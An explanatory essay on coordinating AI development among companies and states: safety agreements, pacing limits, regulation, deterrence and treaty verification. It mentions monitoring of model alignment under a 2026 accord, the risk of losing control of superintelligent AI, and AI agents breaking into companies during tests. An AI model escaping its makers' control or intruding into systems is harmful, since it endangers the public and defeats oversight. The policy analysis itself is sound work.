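In a 2020 report, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large, for example above 1% of the world's economic output. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so this threshold would be about $1 trillion in annual profits. A company might sign because the promise costs it almost nothing today.

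The effect on a race depends on who gets the money. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a developer that cuts safety alone gets 5, and its careful rival gets 0. If the winner has to give half to charity, it keeps 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both kept their safeguards. But the careful rival still gets 0, so a developer should keep its safeguards only if it is more than 67% sure that the other will. If that half goes to the rival instead, the careful developer gets 2.5, and keeping its safeguards is the better choice whatever the other does.

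O'Keefe and colleagues meant the money to benefit humanity broadly, which is closer to the case where it goes to charity. Their clause could therefore make cheating less tempting without protecting a careful company against one that cheats. A company could evade the clause by moving its profits to another firm, spending them on new data centres, or renegotiating once it had become too powerful for anyone to sue.

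Askell and colleagues quote a related promise that OpenAI made in 2018. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. This would make losing less damaging for a careful rival, but OpenAI would decide which projects qualified.

### An agreed limit on speed

Companies could follow all these measures and still develop AI as fast as they like. Amodei's November essay proposes a limit aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

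A wait has a greater effect as AI research gets faster. The table below assumes that each model must help build the next one, and uses invented times for that work.

| Time to build the next model | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60 days** | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| **10 days** | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait between generations of AI models allows only about four generations a year, however fast the work becomes. If rivals have to wait too, this removes much of the advantage of automating research quickly, but a company that waits alone loses the time.

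A required wait between model generations limits the number of generations but not how much each improves on the last. A company might respond by making fewer, larger jumps, which would leave people with a less familiar system to study each time. It could also describe a new model as too small an advance to count, or classify capability research as safety work, and an inspector would need access to internal records to catch either. Using the previous model for research during the wait would break no rule, because the wait applies only to new models.

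### What companies agreed to in 2026

Public support for some kind of joint restraint grew quickly during 2026. In early June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short request for the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

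The signatories did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed about what they wanted. In The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google described pacing as extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, though he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing the tools before the government did. The signatures showed rivals that senior people elsewhere shared their worry, which can help in an assurance game, but they did not commit any company to anything.

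Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, proposing three steps: embedded evaluators, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should control the pace of frontier development and promised to adopt embedded evaluators as well. Musk briefly endorsed the essay, and Hassabis described it as the right path forward. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the obstacles, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump.

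On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* sets out its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
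- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories acknowledged that its terms might later become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. The four layers could catch a company that breaks its own rules, but they set no shared limit on risk or speed.

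They also let each company choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a company that sells this kind of assurance and would benefit from stricter accreditation.

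By the end of November, the companies had carried out only part of what they had discussed:

| Measure | Who had committed to it | Position at the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Anthropic and OpenAI, voluntarily | METR was working inside Anthropic, while OpenAI had sought control over what reviewers could publish |
| **Common limits on speed** | No group of companies | Anthropic had adopted its 14-day wait alone, and Amodei was asking Congress for a law |
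| **The accord's auditors and board reviews** | The six signatories, voluntarily | The White House had yet to announce the companies' target dates |

On 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to tell when a company has broken its promise, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them.

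The industry as a whole showed little sign of slowing down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases broke no agreement, and even Amodei's plan would let companies keep training models if they took enough time over safety. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace is also a poor test of the September proposal, because much of the comparison covers the months before it. Anthropic did delay its next model on its own, but by then the second step of Amodei's plan, which would have bound its rivals too, had produced no common limit.

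### When competition law gets in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm, a test known as the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the justification, and these can include agreements to limit output. According to an article in Lawfare, a joint pause by AI developers might be condemned outright too, because direct competitors would be agreeing when to bring products to market.

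Clear triggers, an end point and a referee would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also make it look more like a detailed cartel agreement. Competition law treats such agreements with suspicion for good reason. As Askell and colleagues note, a price war is also a collective action problem for companies, and customers gain when companies fail to solve it. Companies that wanted to avoid a price war could present an agreement to delay cheaper products as a safety measure.

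Cooperation is less likely to break competition law if each company remains free to decide what it sells and when. Companies keep that freedom when they publish a method for detecting sabotage or warn others about a faulty contractor. A common safety test is somewhat riskier, since established companies could design it to exclude a newcomer. Agreeing on a maximum size for training runs or an earliest release date carries much more legal risk. Even a meeting about incidents could create legal problems if the participants exchanged their release plans.

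A company that slows development on its own has made no agreement with its rivals. The law is less clear when its chief executive says publicly that the company would pause if its rivals did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, has treated invitations to fix prices as unlawful even when nobody accepted them. Whether it would treat an invitation to pause for safety the same way is uncertain.

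Fear of an investigation can also prevent cooperation that would be legal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes this fear within frontier companies and cites Anthropic's request for official guidance on what they may do together. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, but Amodei thought some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Both can be right, because a company can accept embedded evaluators without any agreement with its competitors, while a common speed limit requires one.

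Another Lawfare article suggests that Congress could create a safe harbour to protect a category of safety cooperation from liability under competition law, or copy the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. It also suggests that, without new legislation, the Department of Justice and the FTC could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help companies doing research together but would not clearly protect a pause.

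Congress could avoid most of the problem by imposing a speed limit itself, because companies would then be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with each other. US law generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a rule, even if it would restrict competition.

### Do common rules protect the companies that write them?

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that Amodei's November proposals would let established developers write the rules and shut others out, because only companies with large legal teams could afford to comply. He also objected that Amodei said a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

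Compliance costs give the charge some support because they can take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If audits and reports cost every developer a hypothetical $20 million a year, they would take 0.04% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion and 4% at one that earns $500 million. The market is already concentrated. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* expresses concern that a handful of companies control frontier models and that AI depends on the equally concentrated markets for cloud computing and advanced chips.

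Critics can also point to Anthropic's lobbying. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's AI systems. By thezvi's account, the draft was stronger than a competing bill in some ways and weaker in others. In a later essay, Amodei argues instead that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that a company that complies should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

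Supporters of common rules can reply that the rules need not apply to small companies, and that a limit on the pace of development would hold back the leader most. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, a developer three months behind could catch up during a single 90-day wait. It would then face the same limit, so overtaking the leader would be harder than catching up. Such a limit does not seem designed to protect the leader, although the leading companies as a group might still gain if the rules kept investors away from newcomers.

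Expensive paperwork that applies to everyone therefore favours large companies, but a wait that applies only at the frontier doesn't. Limiting the agency's powers would also partly address Le Pogam's worry about officials. An agency that could only extend a fixed wait, and had to give reasons that a court could review, would have much less power than one that licensed every model.

### European and state rules

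Federal rules for frontier AI in the United States are still largely voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The European Union, California and New York have gone further:

| | EU code of practice | California's SB-53 | New York's RAISE Act |
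|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has to comply** | Companies that sign the code, which is written for providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, with most duties only for those that earn over $500 million a year | Large developers, with similar size limits |
| **Main duty** | Follow a common process for assessing and reducing severe risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
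| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the EU's AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| **Start** | Fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

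Signing the EU code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the requirements of the AI Act, the law behind the code. Signatories must evaluate their models, protect them against theft and normally bring in independent outside evaluators. The code sets common minimum requirements for how companies manage risk, but each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

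California's SB-53 mainly requires disclosure, so a company that publishes a weak framework and keeps to it complies with the law. If one company promises 30 days of outside testing and another promises three, both comply, and the first can cut its promise to three days if it publishes the change and a justification. thezvi reports that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB-53 that is weaker than its own *Responsible Scaling Policy* and has no binding provisions on internal use of models. A company that does this risks fines only for breaking the weaker document.

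New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban and followed California's approach. Disclosure can still build trust, but where trust is not enough, disclosure has to lead customers, courts or regulators to penalize careless conduct.

Fines can be much larger in the EU than in California. Suppose a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could earn $200 million by skipping a required test, and has a 20% chance of getting caught. The largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, so the expected penalty would be $300 million, enough to deter the company. In California, the expected penalty for a single violation would be $200,000.

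The EU code lets companies use other developers' models as a reference in two limited ways. A company does not have to meet the code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. It can also do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a reference model whose risks are acceptable, but this requires detailed knowledge of the reference model, which a company has for its own earlier models but will rarely have for a rival's. Neither provision allows a company to weaken its safeguards just because a competitor's are weaker, so the code is stricter on this point than some of the competitor clauses.

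Askell and colleagues warn that because AI companies can relocate fairly easily, national rules might lead governments to compete for them by regulating less. The EU's rules apply to models on the European market wherever the developer trained them, so a company could not escape the rules just by moving its office. It could still keep its best model out of Europe and use it elsewhere, though it would lose European customers.

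A speed limit would be easier to escape in this way, because it restricts internal research, which needs no customers in the country that sets the limit. A developer could move that research to a data centre abroad, or foreign rivals could continue theirs while domestic companies waited. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so two 90-day waits in the United States alone could use up a six-month lead.

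## Managing competition between states

If the United States or China breaks an agreement limiting the speed of AI development, it faces only the consequences that other governments are willing and able to impose, because no regulator can fine either country.

Governments may also have more to lose than companies, because a state that falls behind may fear that it will no longer be able to defend itself, while a company loses customers. Suppose a player that shows restraint alone in the original assurance game scores −10 instead of 0, with −10 as an invented figure for military defeat. The player then has to be more than 92% sure that its rival will also show restraint, rather than 50%. Secrecy makes such confidence hard to reach. Anthropic let six METR employees work inside the company, but a government is unlikely to let a rival's officials into a classified AI project.

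### When a precaution looks like a threat

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. Those states respond with their own precautions, and all of them can end up less secure. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950.

Suppose state A trains an AI model to find flaws in the software that runs its own power stations. The same model could find flaws in state B's power stations. B cannot see what A intends, so it trains a similar model. Neither state set out to build a weapon, but both now have one, and A takes B's model as a sign that B is preparing an attack.

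In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attack is easier than defence. Defensive and offensive uses of AI in cybersecurity are hard to tell apart, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. It is less clear whether AI makes attack easier than defence, since a defender that finds a flaw first can repair it.

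Trade in AI chips shows a similar pattern. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues American laboratories need to stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. He also says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy, because they are trying to develop their own. If they succeed, the United States will have less control over China's chip supply.

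A state that wants to dominate its rival is not in a security dilemma, and reassuring it would only help it. Governments usually can't be certain whether they face such a rival, and the three main strategies for managing the race deal with this uncertainty differently.

### Keeping a lead and spending it on safety

One strategy is for a state to stay far enough ahead that it can slow down when AI development becomes dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States should do this. He wrote that a two-year lead would give a country room to get safety right, while a two-month lead would force it to rush. The strategy depends on the lead being real and lasting, on extra time making AI safer, and on the leader using that time for safety.

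Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is nine months ahead and that six months of safety work would cut its chance of disaster from 30% to 12%. It can do the work and still finish three months before its rival. But if it has overestimated its lead by four months, the rival will finish a month before the safety work is done. A thief who copied the leader's model weights could also end the lead in a day.

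Intelligence agencies can badly misjudge a rival's progress. On 20 September 1949, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. President Truman responded in January 1950 by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb. A government that finds its lead shrinking may be less willing to use the remaining time to take precautions.

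Rivals have no good reason to believe a promise of future caution. They see a country trying to get far ahead in a technology with military uses, and the security dilemma gives them a reason to speed up. Tan cites Aschenbrenner's essay as an example of treating safety testing as a burden that the United States cannot bear. This reading is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's argument for a safety margin, but a foreign government could easily read the essay the same way.

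### Why racing may defeat its own aim

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. They consider a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. A state would take great risks to get there first only if it expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. If that is true, three dangers follow:

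- War: a rival that expects to lose everything has a reason to attack before the leader finishes.
- Loss of control: a system powerful enough to defeat another great power would also be very dangerous to its makers, and a race gives them little time to learn how to control it.
- Loss of democracy: the few people who control the system could escape the checks that normally limit a government, even in the country that wins.

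The risks of racing compound. Suppose a state enters a race that has a 10% chance of leading to war. If there is no war, the state has a 70% chance of winning, and if it wins, a 70% chance of keeping control of its AI. Its chance of winning safely is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 44%, before allowing for any damage to its own democracy. If every other outcome is equally bad, the state should prefer an agreement with a better than 44% chance of holding.

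Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the assurance game. This holds only if both governments see the danger this way. A government that puts its chance of keeping control at 95% would expect to win safely about 60% of the time and would demand a more reliable agreement. One that expects AI to bring only a large, temporary advantage does not face this dilemma, though it also has less reason to hurry. A government that is sure its rival will go ahead regardless is in the situation described by Tan's preemption model, where the prospect of a worse disaster does not deter it.

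### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to stop one another from building superintelligence, by force if necessary. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries, its rivals face domination if it succeeds or a shared catastrophe if it loses control, so they have a strong reason to sabotage the project. The threat of sabotage should deter states from starting one.

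A state could begin by covertly sabotaging a rival's AI project, using spies or hackers to spoil a training run. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the project's power supply and computers, and finally bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that this threat of sabotage already exists and that states should make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. They combine this proposal with measures to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen each country's own industry.

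MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in when a state uses force. A nuclear state can wait until an enemy attacks and then retaliate with its surviving weapons, but a state relying on MAIM has to act before its rival finishes its AI project, on evidence that may be unclear. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND worry that the proposal could make states quicker to attack each other. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that intelligence agencies could recognise the moment to act, since a breakthrough in algorithms might not affect the size of a data centre.

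False alarms would be common even with good intelligence on rivals' projects. Suppose that 1 in 20 large AI projects is a bid for superintelligence, and that an agency identifies 60% of these bids but raises the alarm over 5% of ordinary projects. Only about 39% of its alarms would be correct, so a state that acted on every alarm would attack ordinary projects more often than dangerous ones.

Sabotage may also achieve little. A rival set back three months can repair the damage, spread its computers over more sites and hide them better, making the next attack harder. The threat of sabotage works only while projects remain vulnerable, yet Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security that could withstand leading states. A developer that protected its weights that well would be safer from theft but also harder to sabotage, and its rivals could take the new security as preparation for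 a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence does not need perfect information or exact red lines, and that nuclear deterrence has survived considerable ambiguity. This is a fair answer to critics who demand certainty. But nuclear ambiguity mostly encouraged states to wait, whereas under MAIM a state that waits too long loses its chance to act.

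### A limit that each side can check

A treaty would let states stop dangerous projects without attacking them. The most detailed draft comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and monitor runs above 10^22. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the ban would cover training runs far smaller than those used for today's leading models. People could keep using existing models.

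Members would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a facility that the coalition monitors. The threshold is this low so that chips outside those facilities would take years to perform 10^24 operations. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 of them would need about five years, while 10,000 would need about three days. The draft would also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to verify. It would allow members to act against states that broke the rules, by sabotage if other measures failed.

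Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such an agreement. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

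Senior Chinese experts are also reluctant to slow AI development. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who heads a laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. However, Gao was willing to restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. This is close to what Amodei wants to slow down, so a narrow limit on AI that improves itself may have a better chance than a general ban. The narrow limit would be harder to check, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what researchers are using them for.

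Enforcing the research ban would mean watching people as well as computers, because scientists need little equipment to work out a better algorithm. A government could use these surveillance powers against its critics, and many researchers would object to them even if no government abused them.

### From declaring chips to punishing a cheat

Verification of a limit on training would have four main steps:

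- Declare: each state lists its large computing facilities and the chips in them. Inspectors compare the list with manufacturers' sales records. If companies have sold a country 1,000,000 chips and it declares 940,000, it has to account for the other 60,000.
- Monitor: devices in or beside the chips record how much work they do and of what kind.
- Inspect: visitors check that the chips are where the records place them and that nobody has tampered with the devices.
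- Respond: members ask for an explanation, then demand more inspections, cut off chip supplies or impose sanctions.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could monitor AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of how it trained each model, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check that the record matched the snapshots. They would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a banned training run used 5% of a facility's racks, inspecting 45 racks at random would give about a 90% chance of finding at least one rack used in the run.

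Both sides of an AI agreement would worry that inspectors were spies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to confirm compliance while keeping models and data confidential. It identifies six largely independent approaches, from security features built into chips to protection for whistleblowers, so that one failure would not undermine the whole system. But it notes that some of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

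Export controls may provide some of the chip tracking needed for a treaty. Members of Congress want to require location tracking on advanced chips licensed for export, according to Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*. This would help to count chips abroad, but it would give China no information about chips in the United States. A treaty would need tracking that both sides could trust.

### When cheating pays

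A state that cares only about its expected gains will keep to an agreement if:

detection probability × penalty > (1 − detection probability) × gain

Suppose a state would gain $300 billion by cheating undetected and pay a $700 billion penalty if caught. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected gain is $150 billion and the expected penalty is $350 billion, so cheating doesn't pay. To deter cheating, the chance of detection has to be above 300/(300 + 700), or 30%.

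Algorithmic progress can push it below that level. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If a secret project needs 80,000 chips when the agreement starts, it will need only 10,000 two years later. At a rough 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, its power use would fall from 112 megawatts to 14, which is much easier to hide among ordinary factories. The detection probabilities in this table are invented:

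| Time since the agreement | Chips needed | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Expected gain | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 80,000 | 50% | $350 billion | $150 billion | No |
| **16 months** | 20,000 | 35% | $245 billion | $195 billion | No |
| **24 months** | 10,000 | 25% | $175 billion | $225 billion | Yes |

To deter cheating after two years, the penalty would have to exceed $900 billion, or inspectors would have to get better at finding small facilities. The ban on algorithmic research in MIRI's draft is meant to slow the decline in the number of chips a secret project needs. If the ban lengthened the time it takes for that number to halve from 8 months to 16, a secret project would still need about 28,000 chips after two years.

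Hidden facilities weaken deterrence from the start. If inspectors would catch 90% of cheating at declared sites but only 20% at secret ones, a state that can build a secret site will cheat there, so its chance of being caught is 20%. Better monitoring of declared sites won't raise that chance, but tracking every chip from the factory might, as might defectors, satellite images and records of electricity use.

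Detection also has to come before the cheat finishes and can no longer be punished. If half the discoveries came too late, a 50% chance of detection would deter no better than a 25% chance, and cheating would be worthwhile from the start. The required chance of detection also rises with the value of success. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting control over its rivals might value success at $10 trillion. With the same $700 billion penalty, the chance of detection would have to exceed 93% to deter it. Verification is therefore most reliable when it stops projects well before success would be decisive, which is one argument for MIRI's low limits.

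The formula also leaves out states with the payoffs of the assurance game, for which even imperfect checks may be enough.

### Forty-three simulated races

No two states have ever raced to build superintelligence, so researchers have used role-play to simulate such a race. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies. Each round, they choose policies and invest in research, and they may negotiate or act in secret. A tree of technologies determines what they can develop next, and facilitators decide the results of their actions, partly by chance.

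*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games run over four years. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable, and avoiding catastrophe usually depended on cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Teams often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team could wipe out a rival's lead by stealing its work. An unexpected crisis could also change the course of a game.

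The importance of theft suggests that a state planning to use its lead to work on safety could lose that lead to theft, and the fragility of the agreements is consistent with the case for verification. Neither result can show how real governments would behave. The players had no armies, voters or intelligence agencies, and they could take risks without suffering the consequences. The designers also decided which technologies were possible and how dangerous they were, so the results may reflect those assumptions.

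The lessons come from the facilitators' experience, not from a controlled comparison. A stronger study would randomly select some groups to receive a way to verify agreements, then compare how many agreements survived with and without it. The 43 games are more useful for revealing problems that planners have overlooked than for estimating how likely those problems are.

### What the United States and China have agreed

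The US and China first discussed AI in this series of talks in September 2026, during trade negotiations in New York. Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the discussion, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry, as reported in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly.

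| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| **Incidents** | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| **Choice of term** | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording |
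| **Shenzhen meeting, 19 November** | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that officials had set the next round for the 27th. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month.

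In early December, The Free Press Journal, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. The presidents discussed AI there, so the White House could count their meeting as the promised exchange. But no one had yet publicly confirmed that officials had held the separate round planned for November.

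The military understanding is similarly uncertain. Bessent announced it on television the day after the meeting, and VOA notes that no written statement included it. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, but neither government has explained what counts as human involvement, which could mean an officer approving each strike or only the campaign as a whole.

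The incident channel has a more practical purpose, which is to let a government explain an accident before the other side retaliates. One of its AI agents might, for example, accidentally break into a hospital or power company in the other country, as agents have already broken into companies during tests. But a state that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. Technical records could make the explanation more believable. Suppose one side thinks there is a 20% chance that an intrusion was deliberate, and that the records would point to an accident in 90% of real accidents and 30% of disguised attacks. Records pointing to an accident would then lower its estimate to about 8%.

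Governments can only notify each other of AI incidents they know about. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that the US and China would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. California's 15-day deadline for most reports would be far too long in a crisis. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media account, wrote that the November talks should settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. It also wanted a shared definition of a major risk, according to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

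None of this would slow development or limit what either country can build. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He still saw the talks as a way to build confidence. A working channel could give the two governments practice in sharing technical evidence, which any verified limit would require. Trump and Xi were due to have another chance to discuss it at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
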